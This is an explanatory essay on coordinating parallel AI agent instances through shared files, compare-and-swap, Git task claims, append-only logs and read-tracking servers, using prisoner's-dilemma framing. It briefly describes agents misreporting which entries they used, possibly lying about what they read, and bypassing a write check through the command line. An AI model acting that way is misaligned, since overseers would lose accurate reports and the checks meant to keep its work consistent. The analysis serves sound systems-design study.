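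A designer who cares which instance leads has to settle that separately. *CoAgent*'s own method ranks the agents at launch and makes the final result match that order. With a shared file, the designer could tell B to wait until A's entry appears, but B would then need a fallback in case A never runs.

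## Compare-and-swap: task claims in Anthropic's compiler project

A lock makes an instance wait before it starts to think. With compare-and-swap, both instances can think at the same time, and the store checks each write when it arrives. Along with the new value, an instance sends the value it expects to find in the record. Herlihy (1991), in *Wait-Free Synchronization*, defines the operation roughly like this:

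```
compare_and_swap(record, expected, new):
    found = record
    if found == expected:
        record = new
    return found
```

The operation is atomic, so no other write can come between the comparison and the change. If an instance gets back the value it expected, its write succeeded. If it gets back anything else, its write failed, and it now has the record's actual contents.

Suppose again that A and B each think for 30 seconds, and B starts ten seconds after A:

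| Time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | reads the empty record, starts thinking | |
| 12:00:10 | | reads the empty record, starts thinking |
| 12:00:30 | swaps "empty" for "A cooperates" and succeeds | |
| 12:00:40 | | tries to swap "empty" for "B defects" and gets back "A cooperates" |

So far, this is the same race as with an unprotected file, because B chose to defect without knowing A's move. B's next step determines which game they play. If B considers A's entry and chooses again, it becomes the follower and can still copy A's cooperation. But B can also resubmit its old choice with "A cooperates" as the expected value. That swap succeeds, and the record shows A's move followed by B's, although neither knew the other's move when choosing. The record would look the same if B had reconsidered and still defected.

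This assumes that B waits for its swap to succeed before it moves, since a failed swap can't stop a move B has already made. It also assumes that A will do what its entry says, though A could still act differently. A developer can avoid both problems by making the entry itself the move, for example by having a program pay out according to the record once it contains both entries. *CoAgent* ranks the agents, and an agent's payments and other actions that no tool can undo are held back until every agent with an earlier rank has finished.

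### Choosing as if first

With compare-and-swap, an instance's first choice takes effect only if the swap succeeds and makes it the leader. If the swap fails, it gets to choose again as the follower. An instance that finds the record empty can therefore choose as if it were sure to lead, whereas with a plain file it had to consider the chance that it was in a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should cooperate if the follower will copy its move, however common races are. Evidential twins that would defect as followers should also defect as leaders, as they do with a lock.

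This reasoning assumes that the loser chooses again. Suppose a share *r* of runs are races, and a loser sends its old choice with probability *s*. B's move is then blind in a share *rs* of the runs in which A leads. For a causal reasoner, cooperating is still better as long as this share is below the limit that applied to an empty read, which is at least one half. If followers skipped the second decision half the time, the leader's best move would therefore stay the same, but its payoff would fall. With races in 39% of runs, a cooperating leader would average about 2.4 instead of 3 if blind instances always defected.

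The instance that finishes thinking first leads, even if it opened the record second. If A opens the record at noon and thinks for a minute, while B opens it ten seconds later and thinks for 20 seconds, B leads. An instance therefore has a reason to think less if it wants to lead, as in the Battle of the Sexes, and to delay its write if it wants to follow, as in the matching game.

Compare-and-swap replaces waiting with repeated thinking. If twenty instances start together and each needs 30 seconds to think, the last one finishes after ten minutes with either method. With a lock, each instance waits its turn and thinks once. Under compare-and-swap, one instance succeeds in each round and the rest start again, so together they think 210 times instead of 20.

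Optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor adopted after its trouble with locks, applies the same check to everything a program has read. In *CoAgent*'s ten workloads, a version that restarted an agent's whole task after a conflict used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn and was slightly slower. In the test with the faulty services, it discarded about 32 seconds of one agent's work, and the pair took 63.7 seconds instead of 50.2.

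### The loser's second decision

Zheng and colleagues tested what models do after a failed write. Four small open models each proposed an action on shared infrastructure, such as deleting an unused file. A change then made the action unsafe, and a check blocked it. Across 1,839 blocked actions, the researchers varied the message the model received and counted how often it tried the same action again, which was always a mistake in these cases.

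| What the model received | All four models | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The version changed", with data from a replica | 48.2% | 26.9% | 96.5% |
| "The version changed", with the current data | 26.6% | 1.2% | 86.7% |
| "A condition failed", with the current data | 5.2% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% | 0% | 4.6% |

Up-to-date information nearly halved mistakes, and explaining that a condition had failed reduced them much further. In the game, an error such as "version conflict, please retry" may therefore lead an instance to resend its old choice. It would be better to tell the instance that it chose before it knew the other's move, include that move, and ask for a new choice. The models differed so much that the percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model would do.

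*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system for coding agents. The agents share one workspace, in which every file has a version number. STORM accepts an agent's write only if the file and every other file the agent has read are unchanged since the agent last read them. When it rejects a write, it sends the agent the file's current content, the differences from the version the agent had read, and a list of other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

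On 16 programming projects, teams of four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Teams whose agents worked on separate copies passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. The STORM agents also had instructions to explain the purpose of each change in a comment above it, and without these comments their average fell to 70.9%. More than half of STORM's lead over separate copies came from the comments, which suggests that agents need to understand each other's changes as well as have the latest version.

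STORM can't stop an agent from changing files through the command line, which bypasses the check. It detects such changes only afterwards.

### Checking the right thing

Stores often compare version numbers instead of a record's whole contents. Zheng and colleagues found that this check can fail when the model has to supply the expected version number itself. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the write succeeded even though the model had never read that version. In the main test, this led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions and 4.9% of decisions across all three models. No unsafe write succeeded when the software running the agent saved the number from the read and supplied it automatically.

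The same mistake would be hard to spot in the game. Suppose B reads version 0, A's write creates version 1, and B then asks to replace version 1. The store accepts B's entry as if B had read A's move.

Version checks can also block writes unnecessarily. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, the version check blocked an action 80% of the time even though another program's change had left it safe. A check of only the facts that made the action safe never blocked it in these cases. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) makes the same distinction using an agent that plans to refund 80 and has a spending limit. Any change to the limit is a version conflict, but the refund can still go ahead if the new limit is 90. A new limit of 50 also creates a decision conflict, because one of the agent's reasons no longer holds.

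If an instance copies the other's move, a new entry from the other is a decision conflict, but a new timestamp in the same file is only a version conflict. Even the other's move is only a version conflict for an instance that always defects. A developer could therefore make a write fail only if the other instance has moved. This avoids making an instance decide again for no reason, but the developer has to list in advance everything that matters to the choice.

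### Why plain reads and writes are not enough

Compare-and-swap needs support from the hardware, database or file system. Herlihy proved that no procedure using only ordinary reads and writes can guarantee that two instances agree on who leads, unless one sometimes waits for the other.

Computer scientists call this problem consensus. Each instance starts with a proposal, in this case its own name as leader, and both must reach the same answer. The answer must be one of the proposals, so if A finishes before B has done anything, A can only answer "A". Each instance must also finish after a finite number of its own steps, even if the other is very slow or has crashed. Herlihy calls this property wait-free.

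The proof supposes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction:

1. At the start, either answer is possible. If A runs alone, the answer will be "A", and if B runs alone, it will be "B".
2. The answer can't stay open forever, because the procedure has to finish. The instances can therefore reach a state in which the answer is still open, but the next step will settle it, whoever takes that step. Say that A's next step would settle it as "A" and B's as "B".
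3. Suppose A's next step is a read. This changes nothing that B can see. If B then runs alone, it does exactly what it would have done without A's read, and answers "B". But A's read had already settled the answer as "A". The same argument applies if B's next step is a read.
4. Suppose both next steps are writes, to different places. The two places end up with the same contents in either order, so neither instance can later find out which write came first. But the answer is supposed to depend on it.
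5. Suppose both next steps are writes to the same place. If A writes and then runs alone, it answers "A". If B writes first and A immediately overwrites it, A can't tell that B wrote anything, so it answers "A" again. But B's write had already settled the answer as "B".

Every case leads to a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist. This is why writing before reading couldn't settle who leads when each instance found the other's entry. Herlihy credits several earlier papers with similar results, and adds that reads and writes therefore can't be used to build any operation that would solve the problem.

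Compare-and-swap escapes the contradiction in step 5, because the second operation doesn't erase the first. In Herlihy's procedure, the record starts empty, and every instance tries to swap "empty" for its own name. The instance that gets back "empty" is the leader, and all the others get back the leader's name. This works for any number of instances, but some other atomic operations work only for two:

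| Operations available | Number of instances that can always agree without waiting |
|---|---|
| Read and write | 1 |
| Adding to a counter and getting back the old value | 2 |
| Taking the first item from a shared queue | 2 |
| Compare-and-swap | any number |

If the counter starts at 0, the instance that gets back 0 is first. With only two instances, a result of 1 identifies the other as the leader, but with three, it shows that another instance was first without showing which one.

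Sending messages instead of sharing a record doesn't solve the problem either. Herlihy cites a proof by Dolev and colleagues that two processes can't reach consensus in this sense through direct messages, even if each process's messages arrive in the order it sent them.

The theorem doesn't rule out Dijkstra's 1965 solution to mutual exclusion, which uses only reads and writes but makes an instance wait while another has its turn. The theorem also doesn't apply if delays have a known upper limit, which CodeCRDT's fixed wait would need, because Herlihy's proof assumes that an instance may be arbitrarily slow.

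The instances can also use randomness to reach agreement. Herlihy's proof shows that an unlucky order of steps could leave them undecided forever. If they toss coins to decide what to do next, a suitable procedure makes it less and less likely that they remain undecided. They then eventually agree with probability 1, but nobody can predict how many steps they will need.

Instances rarely race over a plain file when they read, move and write in a single tool call. But by the theorem, no set of instructions can rule out a race without relying on waiting, timing or chance.

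### Sixteen instances and a folder of claims

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, claiming tasks through something like compare-and-swap. They worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel.

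No instance was in charge, and the instances could not message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code and exchanged changes through a shared repository managed by Git, a program that tracks versions of files. To claim a task, an instance added a text file named after the task to a folder called `current_tasks`. Carlini writes that if two instances tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

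UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, contains a simplified reconstruction of the code. An instance claims a task in four steps:

1. It writes its name in the task's file.
2. It commits the file, which saves the change in its own copy.
3. It pulls, which fetches other instances' changes from the shared repository and merges them with its own.
4. It pushes, which sends the result to the shared repository.

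Git normally accepts a push only if it builds on the latest version in the shared repository. This is the comparison in compare-and-swap, and a rejected push is a failed swap:

| A | B |
|---|---|
| commits a claim on a task | commits a claim on the same task |
| pulls and finds nothing new | pulls and finds nothing new |
| pushes successfully | |
| | pushes, and Git rejects it |
| | pulls again, and Git reports a conflict in the claim file |

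The rejected push is only a version conflict, since Git would also reject it if A had claimed a different task. In that case, B's second pull would merge the two claims, and B could push again. B has a decision conflict only if Git finds two different versions of the same claim file.

Even then, Git only makes B resolve the conflict. B could replace A's name with its own, and Git would accept the next push because it builds on A's version. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent and that Claude could usually resolve them. That skill is useful for code, but when the conflict is over a claim, B should leave A's file alone and choose another task. As in the game, this second decision is up to the loser.

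The script, at least in its simplified form, has two other gaps. First, the command that writes a claim overwrites any existing file. If B's copy already contains A's claim, B's command changes the name in it, and Git treats this as an ordinary edit. B therefore still has to check the folder before claiming a task.

Second, an instance deletes its claim when it finishes. Suppose B makes its copy before A claims a task, but tries to claim the task only after A has finished it and deleted the claim. B's claim is then the only new file when Git compares the versions, so Git accepts it. B may then repeat A's work unless it notices A's changes after pulling. Programmers call this an ABA problem, in which a value changes and then changes back, so a comparison with the old value succeeds.

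The lecturers also wrote a version for instances on one computer. An instance claims a task by creating a directory with the command `mkdir`, which fails if a directory of that name already exists. The operating system checks the name and creates the directory in one atomic operation. If the command fails because another instance has the task, the instance picks a different one. When an instance finishes its task, the script moves the directory to a different folder, so the ABA problem remains unless instances also check that folder.

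In the prisoner's dilemma, the loser also needs to know the winner's move, which `mkdir` doesn't provide. In Herlihy's two-process procedure, each instance writes its proposed move in its own file before trying to create the directory. The winner's file is therefore complete when the loser reads it, before choosing again. If an instance created the directory before writing its file, the other could look for its move and find nothing. With three instances, a loser wouldn't know which of the other two files to read.

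### When twins write the same claim

The reconstruction relies on Git to report a conflict when two instances add the same file, but Git does so only if the contents differ. According to the table of merge cases in Git's documentation, Git keeps a file if both sides have the same version, whatever was there before. The reason given in the manual for Git's `read-tree` command is that both sides have done the same work, so it doesn't matter which side's version Git takes.

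That makes sense for code but not for claims. Suppose A and B both claim a task by adding a file that contains only "Working on if statements". A pushes first, and Git rejects B's push. B pulls, Git merges the two identical files without a conflict, and B's second push succeeds. Each instance finds its claim in the shared repository and no sign of a competing one, so both start work. B's only warning was the rejected push, which an unrelated change would also have caused.

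A user complained about this behavior in 2014 after expecting a conflict and getting a clean merge. King (2014), in *git merge a b when a == b but neither == o*, replied that Git had no easy way to change the behavior and that it was often helpful, for example when one side had already copied a change from the other. Git 2.51 still included the same table.

Two instances of the same model that have read the same code might write identical files, which ordinary programmers rarely do by chance. Carlini doesn't say what the claim files contained, so it isn't clear whether the project was at risk. But the instances may well have chosen the same tasks. Carlini writes that they mostly picked whatever seemed the "next most obvious" problem, and instances of the same model are likely to agree on what that is.

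The reconstruction avoids the problem by putting the instance's name in the file. Instances with different names then make different claims, and Git reports a conflict. One of Git's merge programs used to sometimes combine two slightly different new files, but Hamano (2013), in *merge-one-file*, describes a change that makes it report a conflict.

The software that launches the instances should assign their names. Instances that invent their own names may invent the same one, since Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model sometimes give the same answer even when only different answers earn a reward.

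Names also help with compare-and-swap in the game. Suppose B tries to write "cooperate", but its connection fails before it gets a reply. It tries again and finds that the record already contains "cooperate". B can't tell whether its own first attempt succeeded, which would make it the leader, or A wrote the word first. If the record instead contains "A cooperates" or "B cooperates", B can tell who wrote it.

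### One bug, sixteen fixes

Claims worked well while the compiler had many separate faults. Each instance chose a different failing test, and once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each worked on compiling a different small program. But the instances got stuck on the Linux kernel, because compiling it was one large task. Every instance ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen instances made no faster progress than one would have.

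An atomic claim couldn't prevent this. It ensures that only one instance holds a particular file in the claims folder, but the payoffs in the game depended on changes to the compiler's code. Two instances can hold claims with different names and still change the same function, each without seeing the other's change.

The lecturers from UT Austin suggest testing whether two tasks are independent by checking that neither changes anything the other reads or changes. Giving the tasks different names or files doesn't guarantee this. For example, if one agent changes a program's interface while another writes tests for it, their tasks conflict even though they are editing separate files.

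Liu and colleagues found similar problems in STORM, even though it checks every file an agent has read through its editor. In runs with up to four agents, 91% of tasks covered only one file, but half of all tasks showed signs of depending on other work. In nearly all failed runs, STORM had accepted both changes to the same file from different tasks and changes outside an agent's assigned files. Each accepted change was based on the current version, but the changes didn't always work together.

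Zheng and colleagues isolated the problem in a small database experiment. One program tried to delete an item if nothing referred to it, while another added a reference to it in a separate table. A check on the item's own row missed the new reference, so the program deleted the item in all 100 trials. Checking the other table as part of the deletion worked if the reference was already there. But when the two operations overlapped, it failed in all 100 trials, because the check could read the table as it was before the reference was added. The researchers solved this by making both programs lock the item's row first, even though the program adding the reference didn't need to change that row.

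Carlini instead made the instances' tasks more independent. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the program could narrow the search by compiling more of those files with GCC. Instances now found different bugs in different files, so they no longer needed to see each other's moves to avoid choosing the same bug.

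This also made the instances less alike, because they no longer had the same evidence. Carlini had already done something similar with the ordinary tests. A quick run used a random 1% or 10% of them. The selection differed between instances but stayed the same across each instance's runs, so an instance could tell whether its own changes had broken anything.

Some bugs still spanned more than one task. Certain pairs of files worked when Claude's compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both, so the instances also had to search for faulty combinations.

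## Append-only logs and records of who read what

In the compiler project, an instance deleted its claim when it finished a task, so a later instance could find no sign that anyone had done the work. An append-only log prevents this, because instances can add entries but can't change or remove them. *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared log as a lasting sequence of records in one linearizable order. A program can append a record or read the records at given positions.

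An append-only log avoids several faults of a shared file. If two instances race to append, both entries survive. An instance that has defected can't erase its entry afterwards. All readers find the entries in the same order, so they can't disagree about which came first. Because the log only grows, a length of 3 always refers to the same three entries, which rules out the ABA problem.

A log also keeps contradictory entries, so if A appends "cooperate" and later "defect", both stay. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents that read two conflicting entries have no principled way to choose between them. The designer has to supply a rule, such as counting only each instance's first entry.

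### Why position in the log is not observation

An append-only log doesn't prevent race conditions. Suppose agents A and B both read the log while it is empty. A cooperates and appends entry 1 at 12:00:30, and B defects and appends entry 2 at 12:00:40. The log is complete and in the right order, but neither agent had seen the other's move when it chose. Anyone who reads the log later might wrongly conclude that B took advantage of A's cooperation.

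*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent writes each intended action to a log before carrying it out. A component called the driver queries the model for the next action, and a replacement driver can take over by appending an entry. If the old driver appends an action at the same moment, the takeover may become entry 9 and the action entry 10. The old driver had not read entry 9 when it wrote entry 10, so every component that reads the log has to ignore entry 10. They would have to ignore it even if the old driver had read entry 9, whereas in the game it matters whether B knew A's move.

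When an instance appends an entry to the log in LogAct, it gets back the entry's position. B would therefore learn at 12:00:40 that its entry was second, and could work out that it had missed one, but by then it would already have moved.

Log positions are more useful if the instances append their names before they choose. The instance in position 1 leads, and any number of others can read its name there. They then wait for its move. LogAct's log has a suitable operation for this, which returns when an entry of a given type appears. But if the leader crashes before moving, the others could wait forever, as they could with a lock.

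### Stating how much of the log the author had read

A small addition to each log entry makes blind moves detectable. In the formal model in Khan's second study, every operation records the log's length when the agent read it and after the agent wrote. The study's smallest example of a stale generation has the same pattern as the race between A and B. One agent reads at length 0, another agent's write becomes entry 1, and the first agent's write becomes entry 2. The fault is detectable because entry 1 was added between the first agent's read at 0 and its write at 2.

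If each entry states the length its author had read, the race and an orderly run leave different logs:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A cooperates, having read 0 entries | B defects, having read 0 entries |
| Orderly run | A cooperates, having read 0 entries | B defects, having read 1 entry |

A's entry is identical in both runs, so only the number of entries B had read shows whether A was the leader. An instance that writes entry *n* after reading the first *k* entries has missed entries *k* + 1 to *n* − 1. For example, if a third instance, C, writes entry 3 after reading one entry, it has seen A's move but not B's.

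A record of who read what lets others recognize a race, though it doesn't prevent one. A program that pays out according to the log could cancel any game in which the author of entry 2 had read nothing, and have the instances play again.

As with version numbers, the software that handles the reads should supply this figure, because an instance might misstate it by mistake or have a reason to lie. For example, a follower that exploited a cooperative leader could claim that it had chosen its move without seeing the leader's.

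### Refusing an entry if the log has grown

A conditional append prevents the blind entry altogether. The instance sends the length it has read along with its entry, and the log accepts the entry only if that is still its length. This is compare-and-swap applied to the length of the log. Suppose now that the entries themselves are the moves:

| Time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | reads length 0, starts thinking | |
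| 12:00:10 | | reads length 0, starts thinking |
| 12:00:30 | sends "cooperate, if the length is 0", which becomes entry 1 | |
| 12:00:40 | | sends "defect, if the length is 0", which the log refuses |
| 12:00:41 | | reads entry 1, starts thinking again |
| 12:01:11 | | sends "cooperate, if the length is 1", which becomes entry 2 |

If the software reports the length correctly, the instance that wrote entry 2 must now have fetched entry 1. B could still resend its old choice with the new length, as it could after any failed swap.

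The log has to check its length and add the entry in one atomic operation. If it labels entries by type, as LogAct's log does, it could refuse a move when another move has arrived but not when only a progress note has.

### A server that logs each agent's reads

S-Bus, the system in Khan's first paper, applies a similar check to shared entries that agents can rewrite. Each entry has a version number, and the server keeps an append-only log of which versions each agent has fetched, so agents don't have to declare what they have read. When an agent tries to write, the server compares that log with the current versions and refuses the write if an entry the agent has read has since changed.

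In Khan's motivating example, four agents work on a bug in the web framework Django, and each writes to its own entry. Two of them read a database description that specifies PostgreSQL. While they work, another agent changes the description to SQLite. Without a check, the two agents would save work for the wrong database, and no error would appear because no other agent had changed their entries. S-Bus refuses both writes, so the agents read the description again and redo their work.

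The same check would work if A and B kept their moves in separate entries. If B read A's entry while it was empty, S-Bus would reject B's write once A had moved, even though B's own entry hadn't changed.

Khan tested the check on four agents that planned a data pipeline together. Each agent designed one part and read all four, so their reads often went out of date. With the check off, 590 of 639 accepted writes followed an outdated read. With it on, none of 638 did, which is expected because the server refuses exactly those writes. It refused about 15 writes per trial, almost one for every write it accepted. Khan didn't measure whether designs based on outdated reads were worse.

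A larger test sent 472,750 competing writes to S-Bus and to two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, set up to make the same check. The test produced 427,308 conflicts, and none of the three systems accepted a write based on an outdated read. Khan's unprotected agents, by contrast, had overwritten each other in all 20 trials. S-Bus is therefore no safer than a suitably configured database. Its advantage is that it uses each agent's ordinary requests to determine what that agent has read.

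### Reads the server cannot see

The server can log only what agents request from it, but agents also use information already in their context. On a set of programming tasks, Khan counted as reads both the agents' requests and their mentions of shared entries they hadn't just fetched. Within a single step, 26.1% of these reads were visible to the server. The share ranged from 16% to 49% depending on the kind of task.

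Most of the missing reads had happened earlier. An agent might fetch an entry at step 5 and use it from memory at step 12. The server's log still contains the first request, so the server can check that version when the agent writes. Over a whole session, the log covered 99.8% of the entries that agents said they had used.

However, agents' reports of which entries they used were unreliable. Khan had judges check whether agents had really used entries in a sample of 400 cases. Of the entries that agents named, a language model judged that 32% had not been used, and a human judge put the figure at 49%. An instance that says it took the leader's move into account may also be wrong.

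The check can also fail when one agent plans and another acts. In an example from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026), one agent plans a shipment, and then the customer cancels the order. A second agent fetches both the plan and the cancellation, and ships the order anyway. It has the latest version of everything, but the plan was based on an older version of the order.

Chen and colleagues tested S-Bus's check on changes of this kind. When the same session planned and acted, the check caught all 30. When a different agent inherited the plan, it caught none of 30, because the server's log for that agent included only its own reads and not the planner's. When the application passed the planner's reads along with the plan, the check again caught all 30.

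The stated log length could also mislead a reader. Suppose one instance reads the empty log, decides to defect, and leaves the plan for another instance to carry out. The second instance reads "A cooperates", defects as planned, and truthfully states that it has read one entry. The defection then looks like a response to A's move, although the first instance chose it without having seen that move. The entry should state what the instance that made the choice had read.

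Chen and colleagues' own system, PlanFence, stores each plan with links to the exact versions of the inputs it was based on, and checks these before an agent acts. They tested it in 30 runs with five live agents, changing a requirement after planning each time. PlanFence caught every change, and the agents replanned and completed all 30 tasks. However, PlanFence depends on the application to record the links correctly, and an input can still change between the check and the action.

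### Receiving an entry and taking it into account

Even a complete log of reads shows only that an entry reached an instance, which may have already chosen its action. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, agents that fetched the new requirement only after generating their action took the outdated action in all 30 tasks. When agents received the requirement before generating their action, they adapted in 28 of 30 tasks, although a later agent with old information then undid their work.

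Khan found the same problem in a test designed to defeat S-Bus. A helper program detected when an agent was relying on an entry it hadn't fetched and fetched the current version for it, but didn't make the model rewrite its answer. The server's log was now up to date, yet all 20 trials still ended with corrupted content, as they had without the check.

An instance can also receive an entry in time and still reason from an older one. *CoAgent* describes an agent's context as append-only too, so a value the agent has read stays there after the original changes. An instance that checks the log twice may therefore have both "the log is empty" and "A cooperates" in its context. Chen and colleagues found that in 15 of 30 preliminary runs without any check, the acting agent had the revised requirement but still took the wrong action from the old plan.

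Up-to-date reads don't make agents agree, either. In another of Khan's experiments, four agents wrote to a single document, such as a plan for an investment portfolio, in which one agent might set the share of stocks at 65% and the next at 60%. All 90 final documents contained contradictions with the check on, compared with 77 of 90 (85.6%) with it off. Khan attributes the difference to the retries, which let more of the agents' conflicting changes into the document. A language model judged the documents, and nobody had compared its judgments of this kind with a person's. When each agent had its own entry, the same kind of judge found no contradictions with or without the check.

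A designer can use reruns like those in Khan's second study to test whether an instance's choice depends on what it has read. In one set, an agent assigned priorities to support requests, and its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. The decision almost always changed when the two values called for different priorities, but not when they called for the same one.

In the game, the designer could replace "A cooperates" with "A defects" and run B several times with each entry, to allow for the model's randomness. If B copies the entry in both cases, A can influence B by moving first. If B defects in both cases, it may have ignored the entry, or read it carefully and defected because defecting scores higher. The designer can't tell which from the reruns, but in either case A gains nothing by cooperating.

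## Records that can still be edited

Most shared files let an instance change what it wrote earlier, unlike an append-only log, where entries are fixed. Suppose A writes "cooperate", and B reads this and cooperates. If A then changes its entry to "defect", it gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

Whether B has read A's move or only an announcement of it depends partly on how the payoffs are determined. If a program pays out according to the record at a deadline, the entry is the move, and editing it before then changes the move. If the entry only announces a move that A makes elsewhere, for example with a payment tool, A can leave "cooperate" in the file and defect without editing it.

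Economists have treated revisable choices in three ways. Under the strictest view, an entry becomes a move only when the player can no longer take it back. Other economists treat an entry as a move to the extent that changing it carries a penalty. Still others treat every entry as one of many moves in a longer game that ends at the deadline.

### Burned bridges and cheap talk

On the strict view, which goes back to Thomas Schelling, a move commits an agent only if the agent can't undo it. Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* retells Schelling's example of an army that burns its bridges before an enemy attacks. The enemy expects heavy losses because the army can't retreat, so it stays away. This works only because the army can't rebuild the bridges. By this standard, an entry that A can freely edit doesn't commit A to anything. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theory also treats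 a visible move as final.

An announcement that doesn't bind A can still influence B. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such announcements can be useful, and propose two tests. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

| Announcement | Self-committing | Self-signaling |
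|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: "I pick my favorite" | yes | yes |
| Stag hunt: "I hunt the stag" | yes | not if a hare hunter gains from the lie |
| Prisoner's dilemma: "I cooperate" | no | no |

In the prisoner's dilemma, instance A wants instance B to cooperate whatever A plans to do, and A has no reason to keep a promise to cooperate if B believes it. In the Battle of the Sexes, one announcement is enough to coordinate the two instances, but if each announces its own favorite, they still have no agreement. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people who keep stepping the same way on a sidewalk.

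Theorists disagree about how much talking helps players coordinate in a stag hunt. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann considered a version in which two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each, but a rabbit hunter gets 8 if the other hunts the stag. So a hunter wants the other to hunt the stag even when planning to catch rabbits, and will say "stag" either way. Aumann therefore argued that the message carries no information. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that the argument is compelling if the speaker chooses a move before choosing a message, but less clearly so if the message comes first.

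Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both orders on students in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent the other a written message about their own choice. The main game was a stag hunt like Aumann's, with a safe option and a riskier one that paid more if both players chose it. Charness used a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

| | Messages promising the better joint result | Pairs that achieved it |
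|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

Messages clearly helped when players sent them before choosing. When players chose first, results varied widely across the six groups. Two groups almost always chose the riskier option, and two soon settled on the safe one. The most cautious statistical test showed no difference between this version and having no messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 7 of the 71 players who promised to cooperate did so.

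Charness's figures also show the incentive to mislead that worried Aumann. Of the 30 senders who took the safe option after sending a message, 19 had announced the riskier one. In another game, the safe option had the same payoff whatever the other player did, as hare does in the stag hunt with the shared file. Only 3 of the 23 senders who took the safe option in that game had announced the riskier one.

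These results complicate the advice that A should move before B can read the entry. That order allows the entry to be true, but A can still lie. If B can't check the entry against the move, B may have less reason to trust A's report of a past choice than A's plan. It would be safer for the payment tool to write the entry itself.

In standard game theory, it doesn't matter whether a player makes a hidden choice before or after sending a message. To explain why the order mattered to Charness's players, Zultan (2013) models the sender as two selves, one that makes the choice and one that sends the message. With AI agents, this division can be literal, since one session may write the message and another, with a different context, may make the choice.

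### What it costs to change an entry

Suppose A's entry is its move, B's reply is final, and A can still edit the entry. After B has cooperated, A gains 2 by changing "cooperate" to "defect". The entry therefore binds a self-interested A only if the act of editing lowers A's payoff by at least 2.

If an attempted edit succeeds with probability *q*, A's expected gain is 2*q*, so A must lose at least that much per attempt to be deterred. When half of all attempts fail, a loss of 1 is enough. But if A incurs the loss only when an edit succeeds, the loss has to be 2 whatever *q* is. If A loses nothing by trying, it will try even when an edit has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

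Binding A isn't enough to make a selfish B cooperate, because B gets 5 by defecting against an entry that A can't change. A limited right to edit works better:

| A's right to edit after B replies | B gets for cooperating | B gets for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 |
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Only if B has defected | 3 | 1 |

Under the last rule, A can write "cooperate" without risking exploitation, and B does best by cooperating too. A partly editable entry can therefore support cooperation between two selfish instances, while a permanent entry can't.

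A single editing fee could have the same effect if it stopped A from exploiting B but still let A retaliate, which no fee does with these payoffs. The fee would have to be above 2 to deter exploitation, which raises A's payoff from 3 to 5, but below 1 to allow retaliation, which raises it from 0 to 1. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 5, exploitation would gain A only 0.5, and any fee between 0.5 and 1 would work.

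The penalty for breaking a promise need not be a fee. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2020) study partners who promise each other a level of effort on a joint project. They explain how unenforceable promises may still improve the result when breaking them carries a penalty. A model trained to keep its word might act as if it faced such a penalty, but another instance couldn't tell from the record how large it was.

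### When commitment grows gradually

Caruana and Einav study what happens when both players can change their announced actions before a deadline, at a cost that starts near zero and rises until it exceeds anything a player could gain by changing. Each player's payoff depends on the final actions, minus the cost of the changes that player made. Players commit gradually, and the model determines who commits to what instead of assuming that one player moves first.

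In one example, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and an established company decides whether to fight:

| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company fights | company 2, newcomer −10 | company 10, newcomer 0 |
| Company doesn't fight | company 5, newcomer 3 | company 12, newcomer 0 |

If each side moved only once, the company would get 10 by moving first and fighting, or 5 if the newcomer moved first and entered. With gradual commitment it gets 12. As long as a change costs less than 5, the company would respond to entry by switching to "fight", which would drive the newcomer out and raise the company's payoff from 5 to 10. The newcomer foresees this and stays out from the start. By the time switching is too expensive for the company, the newcomer can no longer enter profitably.

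The same method applies to the prisoner's dilemma with the shared file. Suppose each instance chooses its first entry freely and then incurs the same rising penalty for every change. Switching to "defect" gains an instance 2 against a cooperator, but only 1 against a defector. Once the penalty is between 1 and 2, either instance can gain by defecting against a cooperator, and the other would lose by retaliating. Both foresee this, so both write "defect" at the start and get 1.

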